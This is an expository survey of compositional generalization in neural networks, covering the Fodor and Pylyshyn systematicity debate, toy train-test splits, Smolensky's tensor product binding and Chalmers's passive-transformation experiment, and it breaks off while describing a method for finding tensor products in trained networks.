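# Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks: From the Systematicity Debate to Large Language Models

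## What is compositional generalization?

Compositional generalization means responding correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. For example, an English speaker who learns that "to dax" means to hop on one leg can obey "dax twice" or "dax backwards" the first time she hears them, because she already knows how "twice" and "backwards" modify other verbs. The made-up verb comes from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), which turned the example into a test for neural networks. Researchers have questioned since the 1980s whether neural networks can generalize this way, and several terms from that older debate are still in use.

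### Four terms

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a linguistic expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. "Brown cat" means what it does because of "brown", "cat" and the way an English adjective modifies a noun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), most contemporary work on meaning presupposes this principle. Idioms are the obvious problem for it, since nobody could work out from "kicked" and "bucket" that "Mary kicked the bucket" can mean that Mary died. The encyclopedia cites an estimate that English has about 25,000 idioms.

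On its own, the principle of compositionality rules out very little. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out that a theory could treat every sentence as a single part with its own meaning without violating the principle. They add that the principle concerns languages, and leaves open what it would take for a speaker or a machine to be compositional. The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated this gap with a miniature language of ten names and ten predicates, which allow a hundred sentences. On those sentences, a speaker who knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them would behave identically to one who has memorized a hundred separate meanings. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, a survey of the debate, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) describe how Evans proposed to tell the two apart by teaching a speaker one sentence containing a new name, then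 testing whether she understands that name with the other predicates. Most of the tests that researchers now run on networks derive from this one.

Productivity is the capacity to produce and understand an unbounded number of new expressions from finite means. "The dog chased the cat" can grow into "the dog chased the cat that ate the rat", and English grammar sets no limit on how many such clauses can be added. Since people only ever utter a finite number of sentences, the claim is about what they could do if memory and lifespan did not limit them. For that reason, Hupkes and colleagues call productivity more controversial than systematicity, the last of the four terms.

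The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced systematicity in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Systematicity means that the ability to understand or think one thing comes with the ability to understand or think structurally related things. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called these two abilities "intrinsically connected", and used systematicity to argue that the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a neural network.

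Compositional generalization and systematicity are different, though much of the literature treats them as the same. Compositional generalization is a behaviour that an experimenter can test by presenting a new combination and checking the answer. In their argument about systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn took this behaviour for granted in people and asked what guarantees it. Suppose a network learns "John loves the girl" and then handles "the girl loves John" correctly, while a second network of the same design, after slightly different training, handles only one of the two sentences. The first network has generalized, but its design did not guarantee that it would, because the second network has the same design and failed.

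Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that researchers keep presenting behavioural tests as replies to an argument about inner representations. They illustrate the risk with a task from animal psychology, in which an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and must then choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Success looked like evidence that the animal grasped the relation "same", until experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how much variety a set of items contained. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a small child who knows that a hidden toy still exists may fail the test because she is bored.

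Russin and colleagues are less worried, because they think behaviour can settle whether a network generalizes compositionally. In their view, its inner workings matter for a separate question, whether the network has merely rebuilt a symbol-manipulating system out of simple units. They seem right about behaviour, provided the test requires recombination and can't be passed by a shortcut. Whether a test meets this condition depends largely on how the network learns and which examples the experimenter holds back.

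### How a network learns from examples

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as a threshold. The weights are the network's long-term memory. Words enter as vectors, which are lists of numbers.

Training usually begins with random weights. The training program gives the network an example, such as the command "walk twice", and compares its output with the correct response, WALK WALK. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Lake and Baroni repeated this step 100,000 times for each network. Nobody writes in a rule for "twice", so if the network comes to follow one, that rule is somewhere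 in the weights.

A sequence-to-sequence model is a network, or a pair of networks, that converts one string of symbols into another, such as an English sentence into a French one or a command into a series of actions. Lake and Baroni used two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a running state from each item to the next. The first, the encoder, processes the command word by word and condenses it into a vector. The second, the decoder, turns that vector into actions one by one, with each action serving as input to the next step. In the basic form of this design, the decoder gets all its information about the command from that vector.

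The transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's large language models, avoids the bottleneck. It processes all the words in parallel, and a mechanism called attention lets information pass directly from any position to any other. The network multiplies each word's vector by three grids of learned weights to produce three new vectors, called the query, key and value. Roughly, the query represents the information to look for at a position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value is the content passed on. In Russin and colleagues' example, the query at a verb might represent the need for a direct object, and the key at "John" might mark that word as a candidate for the role.

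The network scores each pairing by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, converts the scores at each position into proportions that sum to one, and uses these as weights to average the values. The average therefore comes mostly from the words whose keys best match the query. A transformer stacks many such layers. Transformers can serve as sequence-to-sequence models, and a large language model is a transformer trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text.

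Neither design has built-in grammar rules or slots for subjects and objects. Training determines even what the queries and keys represent. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the architecture alone how a trained network will handle "dax twice" and have to test it.

### One toy language and two tests

To test for compositional generalization, researchers divide their examples into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which they use only after training. This division is called a split, and different splits of the same data can produce very different tests.

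For example, a toy language has two verbs, "walk" and "dax", and two modifiers, "twice" and "backwards". A phrase is a verb by itself or a verb with one modifier, which gives six phrases. A command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and", which gives 6 + 36 = 42 commands. "Twice" repeats the action, "backwards" puts the symbol REVERSE in front of it, and "and" runs the two phrases in order. The correct response to "dax twice and walk backwards" is DAX DAX REVERSE WALK.

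A random split puts eight randomly chosen commands in the test set and the other 34 in the training set. Each phrase occurs in 12 of the 42 commands, so at least four training commands always contain it. The model is therefore tested on new commands after seeing every phrase in them during training.

One held-out-combination split puts all 12 commands that contain "dax twice" in the test set and the remaining 30 in the training set. The training set still has plenty of examples of "dax", "dax backwards" and "walk twice", but none of "dax twice".

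Suppose three learners each store what they have seen in a lookup table. The first has an entry for each whole command, so it has no entry for any new command and fails both tests. The second has an entry for each phrase, plus a rule for splitting a command at "and" and running the two entries in order. It passes the random test without a mistake but gets all 12 of the "dax twice" commands wrong. The third has an entry for each word, plus rules for what the modifiers and "and" do. It passes both tests, but it is no longer just a lookup table. It is the kind of compositional system the test is meant to detect. All three learners score 100% on the training examples, so a network's training score doesn't show which of them it resembles, if any.

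In statistical terms, the held-out test is out of distribution. In a random split, training and test commands come from the same source, so a learner that does well on a large sample of them can expect to do well on more. In the held-out split, "dax twice" appears in every test command but in no training command. The training examples don't determine the right answer, since a learner that concluded that "twice" doubles every verb except "dax" would fit all 30 of them. The test therefore measures, in effect, what a learner assumes when its training examples leave the answer open. An exception for "dax" is not an unreasonable guess, because natural languages are full of exceptions. Children learning English, for example, have to discover that the past tense of "go" is not "goed". In *COGS*, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas, Kim and Linzen (2020) acknowledge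 that a model could generalize to new cases in many ways, and they count as correct the one that matches how people generalize.

Experimenters can provide even less evidence. If "dax" appears in training only as a one-word command, the toy language leaves 13 commands for training and 29 for the test, and nothing in the training set shows that "dax" can take a modifier. The person in the opening example is in the same situation. Lake and Baroni's SCAN, a language of 20,910 navigation commands, includes a split of this kind.

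### Kinds of novelty

Lexical generalization, one kind of compositional generalization, means using a known word in a known sentence pattern where the word has never appeared. In the COGS training set, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", while other nouns appear as objects. The test set uses "hedgehog" as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen cite evidence that children can generalize in this way at 20 months.

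Structural generalization means handling a sentence pattern that never occurred in training. In the COGS training set, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test set includes sentences where such phrases modify the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". Replacing one noun with another in a known pattern will not produce the right reading, because no training sentence has a subject modified this way. Handling clauses nested more deeply than in any training sentence is also structural generalization.

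Length generalization is the ability to handle inputs or outputs longer than any in training. One way to test it in the toy language is to train on the 26 commands whose responses have at most three symbols and test on the 16 whose responses have four. The table of phrases, which got every "dax twice" command wrong in the held-out split, passes this test because every phrase now occurs in training and "and" works as before. A learner can thus succeed at one kind of generalization and fail at another, and a single score can hide that. Length tests are also the closest an experiment can get to testing productivity, because nobody can test an unbounded capacity directly. The categories overlap somewhat, since a more deeply nested sentence is usually longer.

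Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether neural networks could ever guarantee compositional generalization. Experiments can measure how often networks show it and after what kind of training. Large language models have changed the experimental results a good deal. The remaining questions are where these models still fail, and whether those failures are a reason to expect general AI, meaning systems that match people across most intellectual work, to arrive later than it otherwise would.

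## What is the argument from systematicity against neural networks?

When Fodor and Pylyshyn published their paper in 1988, many psychologists and philosophers hoped that connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network, would replace the older view of the mind as a kind of computer. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland led the connectionist movement. Connectionists and defenders of the older view agreed that the mind contains representations, meaning internal states that stand for things in the world, and that a network of neurons carries out the mind's work. They disagreed about how representations are put together and how the mind operates on them.

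### Two pictures of the mind

Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical architecture by two claims. The first is that some mental representations contain others as parts, and that the whole gets its meaning from its parts and their arrangement. The representation of "John loves Mary", for example, contains a representation of John. The second is that mental processes respond to this structure. A classical mind might have a rule that takes any representation of the form P-and-Q and produces P. The rule depends only on form, so it works as well on two paragraphs joined by "and" as on "it is raining and it is cold". Both claims concern the brain as well as meaning, because the parts must correspond to physical states whose arrangement helps to cause behaviour.

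Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) described a connectionist system as one in which meanings belong to nodes, where a node is a unit or a group of units. The only basic relation between nodes is causal, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in another. They compared two machines that infer A from A-and-B. The classical machine writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P-and-Q appears there. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" whose activity excites a node labelled "A". The expression A-and-B on the tape contains the expression A, but the node labelled "A&B" does not contain the node labelled "A", even though its label contains that letter. Shuffling the labels would not change how the network runs.

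Networks often spread a representation over many units, which a connectionist might say gives it parts, but these parts need not mean anything by themselves, whereas "John" in "John loves Mary" does. Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered units that do have meanings, such as John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. If someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active units represent John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, and both loving and hating. The same units would be active for the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. A designer could add a unit for "agent of a loving of Mary", but continuing in this way would take about as many basic units as the language has sentences.

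### From minds without gaps to a classical architecture

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked their readers to imagine learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A learner could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Learning vocabulary is a bit like this, because a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Sentences are different, as no native English speaker can say only one of the two sentences about the mats. They used the word "punctate" for a mind with arbitrary gaps, such as one that could think exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts. Their argument runs as follows:

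1. There are no punctate minds. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its structural relatives.
2. This regularity is too pervasive to be an accident, so a theory of cognitive architecture has to explain it.
3. A classical architecture explains it. If the thoughts that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John have the same parts, and the same rules combine those parts, then whoever can form one can form the other.
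4. A connectionist architecture does not explain it, because a network can have a node for one thought and no node for the other.
5. Nobody has proposed another explanation.
6. Therefore the mind is classical at the level of its representations, and a connectionist network can at most describe how the brain implements it.

The claim about networks rests on the difference between a list and a set generated by rules. Just as any collection of items can be a list, any collection of connected nodes can be a network. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin later called connectionism "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic minds, a phrase that *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses in its account of the debate. A connectionist could stipulate that every network with a node for one thought also has a node for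 the related thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected this reply and asked what mechanism would make the stipulation hold in nature.

### Productivity, compositionality and inference

Linguists had long used productivity to argue for the same conclusion. If people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, a finite brain can't store them one at a time and must build them from parts. Connectionists rejected the idealization that people have this unlimited ability. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", a grammatical sentence that most readers can't understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that limited memory explains the difficulty, and that people easily follow sentences that add each new clause at the end, as in the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built".

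They were nonetheless willing to set productivity aside, because systematicity gives the same conclusion "from a weaker premise", which is harder to deny. Systematicity assumes nothing about infinite capacities, only that people's actual abilities have no arbitrary gaps. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) describes systematicity as the stronger argument, with the weaker assumption.

The argument from compositionality starts from the fact that when the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand another, the two sentences are also related in meaning. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", but this has no special connection with understanding "quarks are made of gluons". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that "John", "loves" and "the girl" mean roughly the same thing in both sentences. The same assumption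 explains why anything that is a brown cow is both brown and a cow. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, counts this as an advantage of the classical theory, since the hypothesis that thoughts have parts with stable meanings explains why thoughts come in groups and, without a further assumption, why the members of a group are related in meaning.

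Inferential coherence is the corresponding regularity in reasoning. People who infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". In a classical mind, a single rule for conjunctions handles both cases. In the connectionist machine, each conjunction has its own node, so each inference needs its own connection. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that such a network could just as well make the inference from conjunctions with one, three or five members but not from those with two, four or six.

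### A language with four sentences

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a tiny language to distinguish having a systematic ability from explaining it. The language has four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, and every speaker can use all four. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "loves", the sentences mean that John loves himself, John loves Mary, Mary loves John and Mary loves herself.

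A lookup table with four entries reproduces this behaviour perfectly, and Goodale and Mascarenhas say that it is probably the most efficient way to implement so small a language. But a table can hold any of the 15 non-empty selections of those entries. If speakers acquired each entry independently with a probability of 90%, about a third of them would lack at least one sentence. A lookup table doesn't explain why no speaker has such a gap.

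Now suppose that speakers have symbols for a, b and R, and one rule that puts a name on each side of R. A speaker who knows both names can form all four sentences, while one who knows only a can form only aRa, and one who knows only b can form only bRb. The rule allows just these three of the 15 possible repertoires, and only the one with all four sentences contains aRb. Aizawa makes a similar point about loss. Someone who stores "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" as two unrelated symbols could lose one and keep the other, but if both thoughts are built from the same parts, losing a part means losing both.

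The table can account for the four sentences if every speaker heard all of them while growing up. That explanation doesn't extend to English as a whole because, as Chomsky stressed in the 1960s, most of the sentences people encounter are new to them. The table would need some way to fill in entries for sentences its owner has never heard or read. Tests of compositional generalization examine a similar ability in neural networks, by checking whether they can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

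### The implementation dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network can behave systematically. They accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, an idealized computer, and hence any classical system. They compared such a network to the VAX, a common computer of the time, whose hardware is a network of electrical elements that excite one another but whose programs manipulate symbols.

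This leaves the connectionist with a dilemma. If a network's representations lack constituent structure, the network may happen to be systematic, but its architecture doesn't explain why. If its representations have constituent structure and its operations are sensitive to that structure, the architecture does explain systematicity, but only because it implements a classical system. Connectionism would then be a theory of the brain's machinery, no more relevant to the psychology of thinking than biochemistry is. Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't object to connectionism in this role, and they allowed that networks might also be good models of some processes, such as statistical inference.

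The dilemma depends on the assumption that a network with structured representations just implements a classical system. Some connectionists accepted the challenge but rejected this assumption. The best known is Paul Smolensky, who designed networks that encode structure without storing symbols side by side.

### Is thought systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn gave little evidence that thought is systematic, beyond examples that most readers will find obvious. For language, they cited work by the psychologist Steven Pinker suggesting that children never treat the internal structure of a noun phrase differently in subject and object position. They also argued that an animal able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle should be able to learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square. They admitted that this was an empirical question, but said they were "prepared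 to bet" on the answer.

The most detailed objection concerns language. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, takes the usual definition of systematicity to be that words of the same kind can replace one another in any sentence without making it ungrammatical. English often breaks this rule. "John put his gear down" is grammatical and "John put his gear" is not, while "stow" has the opposite pattern. "Drench the flowers with water" is grammatical, but "throw the flowers with water" is not. "Each" works in "the men each read the book", but "every" cannot replace it. A defender could divide words into finer kinds, but Johnson argues that the problem returns for any realistic set of kinds. Splitting kinds until no exceptions remain would also make systematicity true by definition.

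These examples show that grammar is less regular than the slogan suggests. They weaken the 1988 argument less, because it is about what people can understand and think. Most English speakers can work out what "I threw the flowers with water" means, and Johnson accepts that some ungrammatical sentences have clear meanings. He maintains that the systematicity of thought is at least as problematic as that of language, but the fact that English rules out a sentence does not by itself show that people cannot think what it would express.

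Fodor and Pylyshyn had already conceded that it is uncertain exactly how systematic languages are. Aizawa therefore restates the challenge as explaining why thought is as systematic as it is. An architecture that permits any collection of thoughts would still not meet this challenge. This seems the right way to save the premise, but if systematicity comes in degrees, an architecture that guarantees it without exception may predict more systematicity than thought has, and a learning process that produces regularities with exceptions becomes a more serious competitor.

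### Is the classical explanation the best one?

The argument from systematicity is an inference to the best explanation. It concludes that the mind is classical on the grounds that a classical architecture explains systematicity better than its rivals do. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, agrees that connectionists face an important challenge, but argues that the inference is invalid and that claiming classical and connectionist architectures are incompatible begs the question.

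*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) describes the general pattern of these arguments. The classical theory can explain some capacity, a particular nonclassical architecture cannot, and so the classical theory is probably correct. An earlier result shows a weakness in this reasoning. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple two-layer network cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Networks with an additional layer can compute it, so the proof counted only against the simpler design. Similarly, Fodor and Pylyshyn could at most rule out the kinds of network they described. Their claim that nobody had a better explanation was about the field in 1988, and later proposals can overturn it.

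### Can a classical mind have gaps?

Another objection is that the classical theory does not guarantee systematicity either. Suppose the rule in the four-sentence language allows a or b after R but only a before it. Speakers would then have aRa and aRb but not bRa or bRb. Their representations would still have parts, and the meaning of each sentence would still depend on those parts, yet their minds would be punctate.

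Phillips and Wilson (2011), in *Categorial Compositionality II*, describe another way a classical system can fail. Some of its representations might put the relation first, as in "loves John Mary", and others last, as in "John Mary loves". Both formats are compositional, but a process that looks for the relation at the front works only on the first. The classical theory avoids the problem by assuming that representations and processes share a format, which its two defining claims don't require.

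Defenders of both theories can add assumptions that rule out such cases. The philosopher Robert Hadley concluded that both theories explain systematicity, since each implies it given the right assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that implying a fact is not enough to explain it if the assumptions are arbitrary. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, compare both theories to Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre and could fit the observed motions of the planets without properly explaining them.

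Their own proposal uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the structure-preserving maps between them. It aims to derive systematicity from "universal constructions", which are determined by a uniqueness condition. The simplest example is the product of two sets. A set P, with one map that gives the lover and another that gives the beloved, is a product if, for any set Z with its own maps to lovers and to beloveds, exactly one map from Z to P agrees with both. If P contains the pairs for aRa, aRb and bRb but not for bRa, it is not a product, because a single-element set Z can have maps that pick out b as lover and a as beloved, and no map from Z to P agrees with both. If P contained bRa twice, there would be two such maps, and P would again not be a product. Only a set with all four pairs, each occurring once, meets the condition.

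Explaining systematicity through universal constructions rules out gaps without a separate assumption for each one, which improves on the classical theory alone. But it doesn't explain why minds would use universal constructions. In 2016, Phillips and Wilson wrote in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture* that cognitive scientists had not agreed on what explains systematicity.

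Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the classical theory more simply. They agree that someone can contrive a symbol system with gaps, but point out that its rules would have to be more complicated. They conclude that symbol systems are systematic by default and networks are not. This reply is reasonable, but in making it they give up the claim that a classical architecture makes systematicity inevitable. They also make the connectionists' task easier. If networks of some design reliably became systematic after ordinary training, and only contrived training produced gaps, they would be systematic by default too.

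## Can a network represent structure without being a symbol system?

To escape Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, connectionists needed a network whose representations have structure without containing their parts as symbols. Smolensky published a design for one in 1990, and the philosopher David Chalmers reported an experiment with a related design the same year.

### Binding words to positions

The simplest way to represent a sentence in a network is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose the vector for Mary is (1, 2) and the vector for John is (3, 1). "Mary saw John" and "John saw Mary" share the verb, so we can leave it out of the example. Adding the two name vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

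Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this by giving vectors to positions as well as to words. He called a position a role and the word that occupies it a filler. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result, called a tensor product, is a grid with one row for each number in the filler. If Mary is (1, 2), then Mary as subject is the grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The network then adds the grids for all the fillers in the sentence.

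| Sentence | Subject bound to its role | Object bound to its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary saw John | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| John saw Mary | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The two sums differ, so the network can tell the sentences apart. It can also recover the words by unbinding, which multiplies each row of the sum by a role, entry by entry, and adds the products. For "Mary saw John", the subject role gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 from the first row and 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 from the second. Dividing by 2, which is the subject role multiplied by itself in the same way, gives (1, 2), the vector for Mary. The object role gives (6, 2), and half of that is (3, 1), the vector for John.

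Unbinding works here because the dot product of the subject and object roles is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so John drops out when the network unbinds the subject. More generally, exact recovery is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles, so adding a separate role for the verb would require vectors of three numbers.

If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the sum for "Mary saw John" would have rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The first column would be Mary's vector and the second would be John's. Smolensky calls this arrangement a register, and most earlier networks used it. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had a separate pool of input units for each position in a seven-letter window. Smolensky thought registers were unnatural in a connectionist model, because such a model gets its power from letting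 each unit help represent many things. In the table above, by contrast, all four numbers in each sum depend on both names.

With only subject and object roles, a network still could not distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", the pair that Fodor and Pylyshyn had used. Smolensky's method lets the network bind the whole grid for each clause to a further role, such as "first clause", before adding the results. This makes the representation larger, since binding a grid of four numbers to a role of two numbers gives eight, and each further level of nesting multiplies the total again. If the network has too few units for a structure, accuracy declines gradually.

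Smolensky proposed that a network would represent symbolic structures in a continuous space and operate on them by satisfying many soft constraints at once. Symbolic rules would describe that processing only approximately. He compared language to particle physics, where a discrete set of particle types exists within continuous mathematical spaces. He did not want to rebuild a symbol system out of units because he expected the result to be as brittle as the original.

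### Recoverable parts

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways a representation can be compositional. According to Chalmers (1993), *Connectionism and compositionality*, he calls a representation concatenative if it contains the representations of its parts, as the written sentence "Mary saw John" contains the word "Mary". Functional compositionality is weaker, requiring only reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back.

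Arithmetic gives a simple example of functional compositionality. Let Mary be 1 and John be 2, and encode a sentence as 2 raised to the subject's number times 3 raised to the object's number. "Mary saw John" becomes 2 × 9 = 18, and "John saw Mary" becomes 4 × 3 = 12. Anyone who knows the code can factor 18 to work out who saw whom, although no part of the number is a symbol for Mary. Tensor products are functionally compositional too, because binding combines the constituents and unbinding recovers them. Van Gelder argued that meanings can be compositional without classical constituents. If he was right, the classical architecture is only one way to get compositional meanings.

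### Turning active sentences into passive ones

A classicist could accept all this and ask whether a network can use structure without first making it explicit. If the network had to recover "Mary" and "John" before using them, it would be working like a classical system with an unusual storage format. Chalmers designed his experiment to answer this objection.

Chalmers used short sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for subject, verb and object gave 125 sentences of each type. Each word had its own pattern over 13 units. He first trained a recursive auto-associative memory, a compression network designed by Jordan Pollack. It took three patterns (39 numbers) as input, passed them through a layer of 13 units and learned to reproduce the original 39 numbers. The 13 numbers in the middle layer therefore had to hold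 the information in all three patterns. For a nested phrase, the network could take an earlier set of 13 numbers as one of its three inputs. It learned to encode and decode all 250 sentences.

A second, smaller network then learned to convert the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive, without extracting words such as "John" or "loves" along the way. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences, using the compression network to decode the results. All 50 came out as the correct passive, and the reverse transformation also reached 100% accuracy.

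The perfect score rules out a lookup table of memorized pairs, but the test of generalization was easy. Each word fills a given position in 25 of the 125 sentences, so the 75 training pairs almost certainly covered every word in every position. The compression network had also trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test. Chalmers did not present the system as a model of learning, and noted that people don't need to see more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. He took it as proof that such a network can exist. Its 13 hidden units could perhaps have learned something like an extraction step, but nobody had built one in.

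Chalmers also objected that the 1988 argument, taken literally, would show that no network can have compositional meanings, including one that implements a Turing machine, which everyone agrees can have them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had analysed networks in which each concept has its own node, then claimed that nothing relevant changes when a pattern over many units replaces the node. Chalmers thought their mistake was to assume that a concept always keeps the same representation. In the worked example, Mary contributes (1, 1), (2, 2) as a subject and (1, −1), (2, −2) as an object, and this difference encodes the structure.

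### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 with two objections. One was that the parts of a tensor product do not exist in the network. A classical machine that stores "Mary saw John" contains a physical token of "Mary", which can have effects. When a network stores (4, −2), (3, 1), no group of units has the values of the part (1, 1), (2, 2). Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such parts are imaginary and cannot explain behaviour because they cannot help to cause it.

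They were right that the four numbers alone do not determine which fillers and roles are the real ones, since the same grid is also the sum of (4, 3) bound to the role (1, 0) and (−2, 1) bound to the role (0, 1). But the rest of the network can determine this by how it uses the grid. If later connections perform the unbinding for the subject, they produce (1, 2) whenever Mary is the subject, whoever the object is. The vector for Mary then makes a regular difference to later processing, which seems to be all that a cause needs to do. Similarly, a listener can follow the flute in a duet even though the two instruments produce a single pressure wave.

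The objection does have force against the view that stored information is enough. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) describes a mathematical counterpart, in which a set of values is recoded without loss, yet no reading procedure of a given depth can extract any information about any of them. Whether the parts are available therefore depends on the reading procedure as well as the code. Chalmers's second network matters because it is a procedure that could use the code.

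Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, when he needed to explain "how systematicity could be necessary". He could wire a network that represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but they said the same architecture would also let him wire one that represents aRb if and only if it represents something unrelated, such as zSq.

Chalmers called this a red herring. A human brain with different wiring might not support compositional thought either, but compositionality can still be a law about human minds. He argued that the relevant question is what would happen if the same system developed under different conditions. A complete connectionist theory would identify a property that makes networks systematic, then show that ordinary development reliably produces it. He admitted that connectionists had done only the first part.

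Chalmers seems to be right about which alternatives matter, but connectionists still have to explain why networks would develop representations like Smolensky's without a designer's help. Smolensky built his by hand, and neither man's work showed that networks would develop them on their own. Hadley noted that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis was correct, other connectionist systems of the time would probably fail as well. Classical theories also have trouble meeting Fodor and McLaughlin's standard, since a classical mind can have gaps in its systematicity unless its defenders add assumptions.

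The two camps did not converge. *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution, describing it as a theory of vectors that encode classical trees. If those trees are what explain systematicity, a classicist can claim Smolensky's explanation as a classical one.

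### Does implementation matter to psychology?

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed that it does, comparing connectionism to biochemistry. Their claim depends on the assumption of autonomy, that scientists can specify and explain thinking without knowing what carries it out.

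Chater and Oaksford's clearest counterexample is an algorithm that adds two numbers by moving 1 from the second to the first until the second is zero. It always gives the right answer, but adding a million to a million takes a million rounds. Most people do that sum in under a second, and researchers had estimated that neurons are slow enough to limit the brain to about 100 successive steps in that time. A fact about the hardware, the speed of neurons, therefore rules out this algorithm as a theory of how people add. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied that the firing of a neuron may not be the right unit to count. Chater and Oaksford answered that the limit would still exclude many theories even if the true number were ten or a hundred times higher.

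They also pointed out that networks can make some inferences without extra rules. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will tend to conclude that gorillas do too, because the two animals have similar vectors and share the connections that changed. A classical system needs someone to specify which animals are similar and in what respects. In everyday reasoning, such specifications could be endless. Someone who sees Fred walk past at nine will infer that he is off to buy his newspaper, unless it is Christmas Day, he is being mugged, or he is already reading *The Times*.

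This reply disputes only what follows from Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of systematicity, not the account itself. Chater and Oaksford called it a hunch that no classical system could be made to run this way, and said people would have to test it by trying to build one. Their argument still weakens the dilemma. "Mere implementation" is a less damaging charge if hardware shapes how people add and generalize, because a theory of the hardware is then partly a theory of thinking.

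### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

In 1990 Smolensky thought the learning methods of the day were too weak for a network to discover representations of linguistic structure by itself. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) tests whether modern networks discover them. Its method, DISCOVER, fits a tensor product formula to the vectors inside a trained network.

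One of their networks reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into the reversed list. The researchers chose a set of possible roles, such as each letter's position counted from both ends, so that M in Q M Z C is second from the left and third from the right. They then adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear transformation, which can stretch, rotate and shift the result, until the formula's output was as close as possible to the encoder's. They gave the formula's vectors to the decoder in place of the encoder's and counted how often it still reversed the whole list correctly.

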